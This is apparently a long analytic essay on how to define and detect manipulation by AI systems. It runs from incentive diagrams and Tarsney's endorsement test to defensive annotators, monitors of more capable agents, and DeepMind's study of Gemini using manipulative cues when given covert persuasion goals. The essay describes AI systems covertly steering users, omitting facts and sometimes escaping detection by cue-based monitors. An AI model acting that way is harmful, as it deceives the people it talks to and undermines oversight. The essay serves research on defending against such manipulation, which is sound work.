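An AI system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward it receives in training. To find incentives, researchers draw causal influence diagrams, which show the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world, and the quantity that training maximises, with arrows from causes to effects. Carroll and colleagues adopt Tom Everitt and colleagues' definition, under which a system has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if a path in the diagram runs from the system's action through that thing to its reward.

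One of the examples is a recommender system, which chooses posts for a user. Call today's post a₁, the user's state of mind tomorrow s₂, and tomorrow's reward, such as the minutes she spends reading, r₂. The post affects her state of mind, and her state of mind affects how long she reads:

a₁ → s₂ → r₂

If training maximises the sum of today's and tomorrow's rewards, r₁ + r₂, the system has an incentive to change a reader's state of mind, because that can increase tomorrow's reward. It might make her angrier today if angry people read more tomorrow. If training maximises only r₁, this particular incentive disappears. Under this definition, a system can have an incentive without having beliefs or wishes, and an engineer could find the incentive before switching the system on.

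Designers can use the same diagrams to find ways to remove an incentive. In a method from Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, designers mark part of a person, such as her moods or beliefs, as a "delicate state" that the system should have no incentive to change. Carroll and colleagues describe one technique for this, which is to train the system on a deliberately false model of the world in which its outputs do not affect that state. The system may still change her mood, but training no longer rewards it for doing so.

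An incentive to influence people is different from manipulation. A system may never learn to act on the incentive, and a system that imitates a manipulative character from a novel may have no such incentive. More importantly, good teaching involves the same kind of path. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises, which has an incentive to change what pupils believe and must do so to be useful. The diagram would look much the same for the eager teacher and for the companion in the ethics talk.

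The diagram is also difficult to draw for a real system. Someone has to decide where a person's beliefs end and her preferences begin, and the system may not divide the world that way. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied these diagrams to language models. They warn that a company can reintroduce a long-term incentive that its engineers removed. If the company repeatedly retrains a short-sighted recommender and keeps the versions that earn the most, it may select for long-term manipulation.

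### Intent, covertness and harm

Intent separates a system that reliably acts on its incentives from one that does so by accident. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that this definition implies nothing about consciousness or blame, and that designers remain responsible for what they build.

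Henry Ashton, who co-wrote the paper, has proposed a definition of intent modelled on criminal law. A system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The companion clearly meets the first two conditions, since it could have talked about something else and can tell from the student's replies whether she agrees. Checking the other two requires knowing what the companion predicts and what it gains from her agreement, but this information is usually hidden inside the model.

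Zachary Kenton and colleagues offer a more practical idea, defining an agent roughly as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects on the world. To apply this to manipulation, one could change how the person responds and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. A monitor could sometimes run this test from outside by opening several conversations with the same companion, posing as students with different opinions, and checking whether all of them ended at the same conclusion. If they did, the companion would probably be steering. But the eager teacher would fail the test too, because she changes her approach when an explanation doesn't work and wants every pupil to end up believing that there is no largest prime.

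Covertness, in the paper's sense, is the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI is trying to change her. The simplest measure is to ask her, but she may be mistaken, and some people say yes to whatever a questioner suggests. A less direct measure is how well she understands the system, for example whether she can predict what it will do, though even designers often can't. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. On their view, a person who knows about an influence has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. That would make the charity's guilt trip coercion, which seems too strong a word.

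Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of harm by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition requires estimating how she would have developed otherwise, since the smoker's and the voter's opinions might have changed by themselves. It also requires judging which changes are bad, and Carroll and colleagues expect such judgements to be politically contentious in realistic cases.

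### The disclosure test

The idea of hidden influence suggests a simpler test: would the influence still work if the sender announced its aim and method? The table applies this test to the six cases.

| Case | What the sender would have to announce | Would it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| The medicine claim | The capsules can't replace the tablets, but the seller wants the sale | No |
| The guilt trip | The fundraiser is trying to shame her into giving | Quite possibly, since she can already see this |
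| The selected facts | The assistant left out a finding that might cost the campaign her vote | Probably not, because she would ask to see it |
| The smoking warning | The health service chose a photograph because figures alone hadn't worked | Probably |
| The ethics talk | The operator chose the conclusion and the companion has been leading her there | Uncertain |
| The eager teacher | The jokes and praise are there to keep him interested until he understands | Yes |

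The result depends on how detailed the announcement is. The voter already knows she is talking to a campaign's assistant, so an announcement that it favoured the bypass would change little, but one that mentioned the missing finding would change a lot. A sender that could choose the wording would choose the vaguer announcement.

The ethics talk shows how the test differs from the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. The companion hides its aim, but suppose the student learns about the plan, looks for the best arguments on the other side, and still finds the companion's arguments convincing. Then the secrecy wasn't necessary, and the companion passes the test even though it deceived her about the purpose of the conversations. She would still have good reason to be angry. It seems better to use the test to find out how far an influence depends on secrecy than to treat it as a definition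 of manipulation.

The test can also raise false alarms. A teacher who deliberately makes a mistake on the board, hoping her pupil will catch it, would spoil the exercise by announcing it. Here it is more useful to ask how the pupil would react if she told him afterwards. He would probably laugh, whereas the student might well feel that the companion had used her.

Despite these problems, an advisor can apply the test without a theory of good reasoning. It can tell the user what the sender seems to want and how the message is meant to work, and let her decide again. But the advisor has to be right about the aim. If it wrongly accuses an honest sender, it may talk the user out of a sound conclusion.

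### The teacher objection

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers, but rejects, designing safe AI to have no stake in what people end up believing. Such an AI would give people relevant information and be equally satisfied with whatever they concluded. Byrnes finds the idea attractive because it fits the way people ordinarily think about manipulation, though he doubts that this everyday notion is coherent at all.

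He objects that explaining something new requires caring whether the listener understands. He thinks the most important use of very advanced AI will be to discover surprising truths and explain them to people. To do that well, an AI has to notice where its listeners are confused and plan how to clear up the confusion. That means planning to change people's beliefs, and changing their beliefs often changes what they want. An AI that didn't care whether they understood would give explanations that nobody could follow.

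The example of the eager teacher supports Byrnes. She tries four explanations because the first three failed, and a teacher with no stake in the outcome would have stopped after one. A natural reply is that she wants her pupil to understand, not to agree. If he found a real mistake in her proof, she would want to hear it, while the companion's operator would see a good objection from the student as an obstacle. Byrnes would probably answer that the two aims are hard to separate in practice, since someone who understands a sound proof will normally accept it.

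Wanting a student to agree and wanting her to understand can lead a companion to act differently when there are good arguments on both sides. A monitor could check whether the student can state the strongest objection to her new view, and whether the companion ever helped her find it. A speaker who cares about understanding should be glad to help with this. The check would miss some manipulation, because a companion could present only objections it knew it could defeat. But it is better than checking whether the speaker has a stake in the outcome, which would make every good teacher a suspect.

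### What the defender can see

Definitions based on aims are hard for a defender to apply, because it usually sees only the message. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or of an ordinary conversation. He doubts that a program that classifies texts by their wording could reliably distinguish the two, because the difference lies in the speaker's motive or in how the message came about. The philosopher Christian Tarsney avoids definitions that refer to a speaker's mental states, partly because of such difficulties with AI.

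All three kinds of defender have trouble judging aims, but some have more evidence than others. A filter that judges one message at a time has almost none. A monitor can detect that a conversation keeps returning to the same conclusion over three weeks. Paul Christiano has suggested asking an AI what it is trying to achieve, but a defender that did so would need some reason to believe the answer.

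Rules about provenance (where a message came from) could supply some of the missing information. The most useful facts would be who paid for the system, what instructions the operator gave it, and what its training rewarded. A label that said only "written by AI" would be of little help, since an AI wrote both the honest and the dishonest messages. The operator's instructions would probably settle the case of the ethics talk, and a list of the documents the campaign's assistant consulted would expose the omitted traffic finding. If honest senders published such records, a defender could be more careful with senders that refused.

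The supplement seller would lie on the form, so someone would have to check it. Outside auditors have trouble getting the access they need even with large companies. When Carroll and colleagues wrote, Twitter had published parts of its recommendation algorithm but not the trained model's weights, which an auditor would have needed most. Companies have little reason to help, because proof of manipulation would damage them. Firms that tailor messages to each individual may also produce so many versions that they can't monitor them all or recover them later. A defender could help by keeping a copy of what its own user received, so that an auditor could compare it with what other people saw.

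No disclosure rule can make a company reveal an aim it doesn't know about. If a chatbot learned to flatter because flattery earned approval in training, its operator could truthfully declare that nobody told it to flatter. The declaration would also have to include what the training rewarded and how the system behaves when users resist, and someone would have to run tests to find out.

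## Influence the person would endorse on reflection

A defender that can't determine a sender's intent can still compare where a message leads the user with where she would want to end up if she knew more and had time to think. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) already describes rational persuasion partly in these terms, as honest and rational argument that leads people to "authentically endorse their new beliefs". Christian Tarsney has proposed a definition, based on endorsement, that researchers could test by experiment.

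### Tarsney's definition

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. He calls it manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. A person is in semi-ideal conditions when she has been given all the available relevant information and has had enough time to deliberate, given the question's difficulty.

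A "statement" can be of any length, so the companion's three weeks of chat can count as one. "Available" information is whatever humanity can access, for example on the public internet. To "endorse" a choice is to judge, from the better-informed position, that it is appropriate for her actual, less informed self. The endorsed choice is usually, but not always, the one she would make herself if she knew more. After reading every trial of the capsules, the man with high blood pressure would have no reason to ask a pharmacist about them, but he would still want his uninformed self to ask one.

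One of Tarsney's three requirements for a definition was that it cover misleading truths, such as a politician's remark that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" when he knows everyone will. People tolerate mild forms of this from each other, partly because they expect it and partly because they are about equally persuasive. Tarsney thinks AI could do much more harm with the same methods, since it can write a different message for each of millions of people and may become far better at it than any human.

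The definition also had to work without attributing beliefs or intentions to a machine, which may have none. If it does have them, they are hard to identify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives some reasons for this difficulty: a change of context easily alters what a language model seems to believe, and models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Tarsney's main reason for the requirement is practical, since an AI that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous whatever is happening inside it.

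Leaving out the machine's mind has a drawback, however. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a behavioural definition of deception by Park and colleagues is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model behaved as it did. An advisor that comments on one message doesn't need to know why, but it would help a monitor that has to predict what a companion will do next month. Tarsney accepts that a system that intends to deceive might mislead people in more situations than one that doesn't.

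### The case against an objective standard

Tarsney's third requirement was that the standard be the person's own. On an objective definition, speech is deceptive if it leads someone to a belief that is false or goes against the evidence, and manipulative if it leads her to do something harmful. Tarsney objects that this would permit AI systems to mislead people for their own good, and might even require it. An AI trained to give people rational beliefs about vaccines might hide a real side effect because some of them would wrongly conclude from it that vaccines are unsafe. Another might exaggerate how quickly exercise improves health.

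To separate well-meant deception from malicious deception, someone would have to decide which beliefs are rational and what is good for people. Tarsney argues that paternalism is mostly unnecessary when everyone agrees on these questions, and that when people disagree, the AI would be spreading the beliefs and values of its developers or regulators.

His own definition doesn't completely rule out well-meant deception either. Suppose a woman thinks a vaccine is more dangerous than she would if she had read all the evidence. Hiding a side effect from her is deceptive about whether the vaccine has that side effect, but not about its overall safety, because it keeps her belief about safety closer to the one she would endorse. A defender could miss the deception if it checked only the broadest question, so it would have to check a message against several.

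This definition depends on the result of an influence rather than the process, so some of its verdicts differ from those of the earlier accounts. Trusting a stranger's directions to the station is harmless if the directions are right. An influence can be manipulative even if it is open, since Tarsney thinks that adverts and political messages can manipulate people who know it is happening. The guilt trip is manipulative if the woman, after learning what the charity does and thinking it over, would rather have kept her money, and legitimate if she would be glad she gave it. The smoking warning is legitimate if the smoker, on reflection, would want to stop.

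More strangely, by this standard the companion hasn't manipulated the student in the ethics talk if she would have endorsed the operator's conclusion after long study anyway, however secretive the companion was. It has still deceived her about why they were having the conversations.

### How to run the test

Tarsney calls his conditions "semi-ideal" because they require much less than the ideal conditions philosophers often imagine, in which a person knows everything relevant and reasons perfectly. In his version, the person sees only what is publicly available, and she may misunderstand it, reason badly or run out of time. He kept the conditions modest so that researchers could put real people in them, or in something close to them, and see what they conclude, without first having to settle what is rational or good.

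Tarsney proposes comparing people's baseline beliefs and choices with those they have after reading an AI's output, and with those they endorse under semi-ideal conditions. For the campaign assistant that gave the voter six facts about the bypass, the test could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit a large number of voters and divide them at random into three groups.
2. The first group votes for or against the bypass without talking to the assistant. Their votes are the baseline.
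3. The second group talks to the assistant and then votes.
4. The third group gets all the relevant public information and two weeks to read it, question experts and argue. Each member then says how she would want herself to vote if she had only an ordinary voter's knowledge.
5. The researchers check whether the second group's votes are further from the third group's answers than the first group's votes are. If so, the assistant is misleading.

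The groups have to be separate because someone who has studied the bypass for two weeks can't react to the assistant as a newcomer would. To rate an AI system as a whole, researchers would repeat the test with many people and many questions, and include prompts that encourage the system to deceive. Evaluators could then publish trust scores, and developers could train their models on the results. But Tarsney estimates that testing even one model would take thousands of hours of human work, and companies can cheaply produce customised versions of a model. He concludes that AI systems will have to do much of the assessment.

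### A message that overshoots

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of people choose option A without a message, 70% choose it after the message, and 60% would endorse it under semi-ideal conditions. The message overshoots the 60% standard but still brings the group closer to it, from 20 percentage points away to 10.

The rule is easiest to state for one person's belief. Let b be the probability she gives to a claim before the message, m the probability she gives it afterwards, and q the probability she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. The message misleads her if

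|m − q| > |b − q|

If b is 0.4 and q is 0.6, a message that raises her to 0.7 doesn't deceive her in Tarsney's sense. To do that, it would have to move her above 0.8 or below 0.4. So a speaker can exaggerate without deceiving anyone, as long as the new error is no larger than the old one, and can exaggerate more when people are more wrong at the start. An advisor could still add the context that would bring her back from 0.7 to 0.6.

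With choices, group totals can hide what happened to individuals. Under Tarsney's rule for choices, a message is manipulative if it tends to make a person choose an option that she would regard, from the semi-ideal position, as worse than the one she would otherwise have chosen. The table shows two ways 100 people could produce the totals of 40, 70 and 60. In both, the message makes 30 people switch from B to A.

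| What they chose, and what they would endorse | If the message helped everyone who switched | If the message misled everyone who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A all along, would endorse A | 30 | 40 |
| Chose A all along, would endorse B | 10 | 0 |
| Switched to A, would endorse A | 30 | 0 |
| Switched to A, would endorse B | 0 | 30 |
| Stayed with B, would endorse A | 0 | 20 |
| Stayed with B, would endorse B | 30 | 10 |

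A regulator rating the message by its average effect would give it the same score in both cases. A defender acting for one person needs to determine which column she is in. An experiment with three separate groups can't show that, so the defender would have to predict what she in particular would endorse.

### Who assembles the information?

The test uses a set of documents in place of a theory of good reasoning, and someone has to choose them. For the bypass, the set might include the traffic finding, a survey of rare newts and a list of the campaign's donors. Whoever decides what to leave out has much the same power over the third group as the campaign's assistant has over the voter. Including everything wouldn't work, because nobody could read everything ever written about animals and duty, and the public internet also contains the supplement seller's website. Researchers could let both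 sides of a dispute add documents, or let participants ask for whatever they like. They could then repeat the test with a different person choosing the documents.

Restricting the third group to public information leaves a gap. If the campaign paid for the traffic study and never published it, the third group won't see it either, and leaving it out won't count as misleading. It would make sense to also show the third group whatever the sender knows, but the defender would then need access to the sender's records.

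The order of the documents could also matter. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) suggests that someone who reads the same books in a different order might end up with very different values. Researchers could check for this by varying the order. If 60% of people endorsed option A after one order and 75% after the reverse, the message in the example would be an improvement by either standard. If only 45% endorsed it after the reverse order, the message would be misleading by one standard but not the other.

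Carlsmith thinks it may be best to tolerate some of this vagueness. Different versions of a better-informed person might disagree about a lot but still nearly all agree that eating as many bricks as possible is a mistake. A defender could follow this advice by warning the user only when a message leads her away from what almost every better-informed version of her would endorse. It would raise few false alarms, but it would miss manipulation on questions where informed people disagree, including most moral and political ones.

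### Persuasion that survives reflection

Semi-ideal conditions don't protect against a bad argument that still convinces people after they have thought about it. Suppose the companion's operator has found a subtly invalid argument about animals that nobody has answered. If students who study it for a month still accept it, their acceptance becomes the standard, and by that standard a defender that talked the student out of it would be manipulating her. Wei Dai's worry about a wrong but extremely persuasive philosophical argument applies here. Someone who thinks the argument is wrong whatever the students conclude is appealing to an objective standard, which Tarsney wanted to avoid.

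Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may consider it brainwashing, but once she has read it she will think it opened her eyes. Carlsmith discusses a possible test for telling the two apart, for which he thanks Carl Shulman. Under this test, persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. The test would flag an orator who can convince his audience of anything, but it would also count against loving one's home town, since a person who grew up elsewhere would have loved a different town. It would not flag the novel, which works because of its content.

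What a person would endorse on reflection may also be an unreliable standard once they have been manipulated. After three weeks with the companion, the student might read every book on the other side and find them all shallow. Byrnes points out that a brainwashed person is by definition happy to have been brainwashed, so ideally the person would judge the influence beforehand. Carlsmith makes a similar point about methods of reflection that approve of themselves: "Self-ratification is too cheap." Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could sincerely say that the process had shown them the truth.

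A monitor could partly address this problem by recording the student's views, and how she wants to go about changing them, before the companion has had much influence. It could also look at what similar students conclude without the companion. But she may have good reasons to outgrow her earlier views, and relying on other students' conclusions weakens the claim that the standard is her own. The problem is worse for a monitor that starts late, since it may not have observed her before the companion influenced her.

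### Unlimited reflection

One response is a stronger standard, which Byrnes considers in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. It compares an AI's influence with what the person would eventually work out on her own, given infinite time and good conditions for reflection. Influence would be manipulation if it pushed her away from those conclusions and good counsel if it pushed her towards them. Paul Christiano also uses idealised deliberation in his model of how an equally capable AI could protect its user.

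Byrnes thinks it is worth considering whether the person would endorse the influence on reflection, but he has several doubts. Reflection may have no definite result, and a person who thought forever might go mad. Many people might not reach the truth by reflecting. An AI that served the conclusions a person would reach after infinite reflection might also refuse correction from that person today. He wonders whether this is still a definition of manipulation or a much more ambitious project of teaching AI what people ultimately value.

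Carlsmith's essay examines the theory that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it. He imagines his own idealised self as a being with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and it can't explain to him why that is better than a world of happy puppies. He has no idea whether it has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. A protective AI that relied on such a being's judgment would give warnings that its user couldn't understand.

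Carlsmith then tries to say which kind of idealisation is right. Giving the person all the facts isn't enough, because facts don't settle how she should weigh conflicting desires. Letting her choose the method of reflection doesn't help much if she is torn between methods or picks a bad one. Letting her idealised self choose the method is circular. The idealisation also has no obvious stopping point. If the standard is what ten copies of Carlsmith would conclude in a thousand years, he sees no reason not to use a hundred copies and a billion years.

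He concludes that a person can treat his hypothetical selves as advisers but still has to choose which of them to listen to. This is less of a problem for a defender than for a theory of value, because a defender doesn't have to claim that the informed voters define what is good for its user. It can tell her that most people who read both sides changed their minds about the bypass, explain why, and let her decide.

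Tarsney's conditions also have an arbitrary stopping point, but anyone can inspect the list of documents and the two-week limit and say what is wrong with them. For the capsules and the bypass, this advantage seems to outweigh the risk of missing deeper errors that unlimited reflection might correct. That is less clear for the ethics talk, because two weeks may be too short and the deeper errors may be the ones that matter.

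### Asking what a day's research would change

A defender can't run an experiment on every message, so it has to predict the result. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, had earlier suggested that users ask an AI for such predictions. They wanted AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A user who could trust an AI that far could check for subtler deception by asking it, for example, whether she would significantly change her mind if she researched the topic herself for a day. If the campaign's assistant said no when a day's research would obviously lead her to the missing traffic finding, it would have told a falsehood that evaluators could catch.

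Evans and colleagues call this truthfulness amplification. They also imagine an independent firm, the AI Auditors, that judges whether conversations were misleading and publishes its verdicts. Once the firm had a long record, a user could ask the AI whether the Auditors would say it had misled her in the past three minutes, and there would often be one clearly truthful answer. She could also ask whether the AI chose a statement to convince her of something, but this is harder to check without reliable tools for examining the model's internals. If an AI refused to answer any of these questions, that would be suspicious.

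Tarsney thinks the idea is useful but not sufficient. People who receive adverts and political messages often can't reply. A careless user may not ask the question, and a capable AI could win so much of her trust that she never thinks to. It could also give a misleading answer that isn't plainly false. A defender could avoid some of these problems by asking itself the question whenever a message arrives, which wouldn't require the sender's cooperation or the user's alertness.

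The answer still has to be interpreted. Even if a day's research would change the user's mind, the research could be wrong rather than the message. A day is also plenty for the question about the capsules and probably enough for the one about the bypass, but a student who spent a day reading about animals and duty might change her mind and then change it back a month later.

### Defensive systems

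Tarsney proposes AI systems that annotate what other AI systems write. A defensive system would assess how misleading a statement is and attach the context a reader needs, such as the traffic finding or the fact that a rival car won a more respected safety award. Tarsney points out that language models already know a lot and understand ambiguity and implication fairly well. Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models could find flaws in summaries that humans had written to mislead.

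To train the defensive system, developers could reward it for notes that move readers towards the conclusions people reach after sustained inquiry. This would require expensive experiments, but only once for each generation of AI, not for every model and message. A cheaper method is to have human evaluators investigate a statement themselves and then score the system's note for helpfulness. Either way, the people who design the inquiry or the scoring influence what the system treats as missing context. Tarsney says that a law requiring such notes would need very strong assurance that the training was politically neutral, for example because the human feedback came from a random sample of the population. Voluntary industry standards and free browser plug-ins would be milder options.

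The notes must also be accurate, so the defensive system must not invent facts. Tarsney expects invented facts to become less of a problem as AI becomes more capable, and deception to become more of one. He would also have defensive systems track which models and organisations regularly mislead people. To make this possible, he wants provenance records for AI-written content to include the exact model, the prompt and the full unedited output.

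He calls the approach "minimal paternalism". The campaign can still send its message, but only with an answer attached. He relies on people to respond reasonably, or at least not disastrously, when they see both sides.

### Weaker defenders against stronger agents

Tarsney also argues that defensive systems could protect people from AI agents more capable than the systems themselves. An agent here is an AI that plans and acts to pursue goals over time. He writes that language models that only answer questions show little sign of having their own goals, even though they reason well in many areas. Such a model has no secret aim, so people could use it to monitor agents that might have one.

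Tarsney gives two reasons for thinking that the defender has an advantage. First, it is generally easier to lead people towards what they would conclude with good information than away from it. The defender only has to give them the information and some time, whereas the deceiver has to work against their natural tendencies and may need to keep them from finding things out. Second, it is hard to mislead people without saying anything false, and a liar has to keep each new lie consistent with the earlier ones, while true statements are always consistent with each other. Tarsney adds that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets, and that great intelligence doesn't make people irresistibly persuasive. Einstein, for example, could not persuade the world to give up nuclear weapons.

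Recent experiments support the first reason only in part. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) compared AI systems that argued for and against conspiracy theories, and found no average advantage for debunking. But the effects of the misleading conversations were reversible, and debunking was more likely to produce very large changes of belief. Debunking also did more to change what people intended to share, so it might still have more influence overall where both kinds of AI compete. Conspiracy theories are a favourable case for a defender because it can look up evidence against them, whereas there may be no such evidence on a question like what people owe to animals.

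The second reason depends on someone noticing the inconsistencies, and the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at noticing false claims. A defender with a complete record of the conversation could do better, but the record would not help against an attacker that used only carefully chosen truths.

Tarsney accepts that these advantages aren't absolute, and that a dangerous agent might need only one or two successful deceptions. He therefore wants defensive systems to test agents before anyone uses them widely. Predicting whether an agent will mislead people is a different task from correcting a misleading statement, and the defender has no natural advantage at it, but its developers could give it artificial ones. The defender could have full information about the agent, while the agent knew little or nothing about the defender. It could also put the agent through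 thousands of invented situations, erasing the agent's memory after each. In one, the agent might believe it was talking to a corruptible general.

The plan would weaken if the most capable language models turned out to have goals. In that case, Tarsney suggests monitoring them with models just below the level of capability at which goals emerge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a purpose-built alternative, a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would check every action an agent proposed and block those it judged too risky. The paper leaves open whether this check would make an agent safe, especially one that hides its goals.

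## Recognising manipulation by its techniques

A defender that looks for known manipulative techniques needs only the text. It doesn't have to find out what the sender wants or predict what the user would endorse after two weeks of study. As a proxy for manipulation, developers usually list techniques, such as guilt trips and false deadlines, and train or prompt a language model to spot them. AI Watchdog, the animated dog in the browser, has a list of five.

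### From a definition to a list

Wachowiak and colleagues took the definitions for their warden from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). That paper contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An AI's output is manipulative only if it exploits biases or misrepresents information and is also likely to damage the quality or independence of the person's decisions. A defender would need a standard for good decisions to apply the second condition, but can do without one by checking for a list of techniques instead.

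El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", because the same speaker often does both. Their example is a fitness coach who cites scientific evidence for exercise and also shames a client about his body. They also don't treat emotion as inherently irrational, since good deliberation takes relevant feelings into account. A detector that flagged all emotional language would therefore flag some legitimate persuasion by their definition.

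El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Rational persuasion can end badly, for instance when someone follows good advice and gives a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to. Manipulation can fail and leave the target's choice unchanged. The paper focuses on the process and maps the psychological mechanisms through which AI persuades people, along with the model features that make each one possible. Developers can look for these mechanisms in a model's output before releasing the model. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest prompting or training language models to classify text as manipulative. They describe their set of mechanisms as an incomplete starting point.

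### Eight cues

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind test for eight techniques, which they call manipulative cues. They chose the eight after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The table shortens their definitions and lists what a detector would need to know, besides the wording, to apply each one sensibly.

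| Cue | What it means | What the wording doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel that she has done wrong, or is doing wrong by not acting | Whether she has |
| Appeal to fear | Causing excessive negative emotion by exaggerating a danger or inventing one | How great the danger is |
| Othering and maligning | Dividing people into "us" and "them" and giving "them" bad traits or unfair blame | How much blame they deserve |
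| Doubt in one's environment | Making someone unsure of what other people or institutions, such as the news, tell her | Whether those sources are reliable |
| Doubt in one's perception | Making someone unsure of her own view, abilities or memory | Whether she is mistaken |
| False promises | Tempting someone with a benefit that is very unlikely to arrive | How likely it is |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow the norms of a person or group | Whether the norm is a good reason |
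| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing someone to decide by stressing a deadline or a shortage | Whether the deadline or shortage is real |

Some of these gaps are easy to fill. For example, a defender can check whether a sale really ends on Friday. Others need a judgement about evidence or morality, so a list of techniques leaves part of the problem of defining manipulation unsolved. Some of the definitions are also stricter than others. Appealing to fear counts as a manipulative cue only if the speaker exaggerates or invents the danger, but appealing to guilt counts even if the person deserves to feel guilty. Under the guilt definition, a friend who tells a man that he hurt his sister and ought to apologise would be using a manipulative cue.

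### The DeepMind experiment

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India). Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject and rated it again. In the policy studies they considered proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they compared two invented food supplements.

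About a third of the participants read flip cards with one-sided arguments. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. In the "explicit steering" condition, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative cues. In the "non-explicit steering" condition, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Afterwards participants could act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition or by giving up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the supplements, funds and campaign groups didn't exist.

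In the policy studies, the model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. A model with a one-sided goal therefore sometimes uses these techniques without being asked to. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering and maligning.

The extra cues made little difference to the policy results. Among participants who started on the opposite side from the one the model argued for, about 49% changed sides under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the flip cards, 31% did. The instruction to manipulate mattered more in health and finance. In health, about 55% changed sides under explicit steering, 41% under non-explicit steering and 46% with the flip cards. In finance, explicit steering was better at strengthening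 opinions people already leaned towards, but not at reversing them. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a detector that works well for British users may need retesting elsewhere.

Akbulut and colleagues then checked whether particular cues correlated with changes of opinion or behaviour in the policy conversations. Appeals to fear or guilt correlated with less change in the direction the model was arguing for. Othering and maligning, and sowing doubt about the person's environment, correlated with more change of belief. These correlations are exploratory, and some may be due to chance because the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. The correlations also don't show what caused what, since guilt may put people off, or the model may use guilt more when someone is already resisting.

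A defender could be misled by how unpleasant a message feels. People tend to notice a guilt trip, but in these conversations guilt was associated with failed attempts. A remark that the newspapers can't be trusted on this subject feels less like pressure, but it belongs to a type that was associated with success. If the correlations hold up, a defender that ranked cues by unpleasantness would warn most strongly about the attempts least likely to work. That would make sense if the aim were to spare people unpleasant treatment, but it would do little to protect their beliefs.

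### How reliable the labels were

The researchers used a language model as a judge to find the cues in the policy conversations. They didn't use it for finance or health because they had validated it only on policy. For the validation, they compiled 499 responses from 271 conversations and collected 5,401 labels from crowd-workers, plus labels from experts and their own team. The judge was right on 94.8% of the clear examples, which two to five outside academics had labelled.

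It did much worse on a harder set of responses, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The judge matched the human labels only 57.3% of the time, and when it reported a cue, the humans agreed in 69.9% of cases. The set contained no obvious negatives, so these figures understate how well the judge would do on ordinary text. But hard cases matter most to a defender, because users can often recognise the clear ones themselves.

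Experts then labelled a small sample of the hard cases. Akbulut and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.05 between the experts and laypeople. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable idea of the cues than laypeople have. That may be so, but 0.15 is very low, and it seems more likely that the definitions are too vague for anyone to apply consistently to borderline text.

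### What one cue tells a defender

A cue is some evidence that an AI has a hidden goal, but its absence is weak evidence that it has none. Suppose a covertly steered model uses a cue in 8.8% of its responses, as in the policy conversations, and that each response is independent of the others. The chance that five responses contain no cue is

0.912⁵ ≈ 0.63

So a defender that relied on the eight cues would notice nothing in about 63% of such conversations, even if it labelled every response perfectly. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would leave even more with none. The same calculation gives 16% for a model told to use the cues.

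False alarms are harder to estimate, because none of the participants talked to an honest assistant. The study included one only in simulated conversations, where another language model played the participant. In these, the judge found a cue in 22.3% of responses from the model with only a covert goal and in 1.9% from a model told to help the participant reach a decision. If we again assume that responses are independent, about 72% of covertly steered conversations and 9% of honest ones would contain at least one cue over five responses.

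Whether that is good enough depends on how common manipulation is. If 10 of a user's next 1,000 conversations were with covertly steered models, a defender that warned her at the first cue would give about 7 correct warnings and 90 false ones. Waiting for several cues would reduce the false warnings, but the defender would miss more of the 10 steered conversations.

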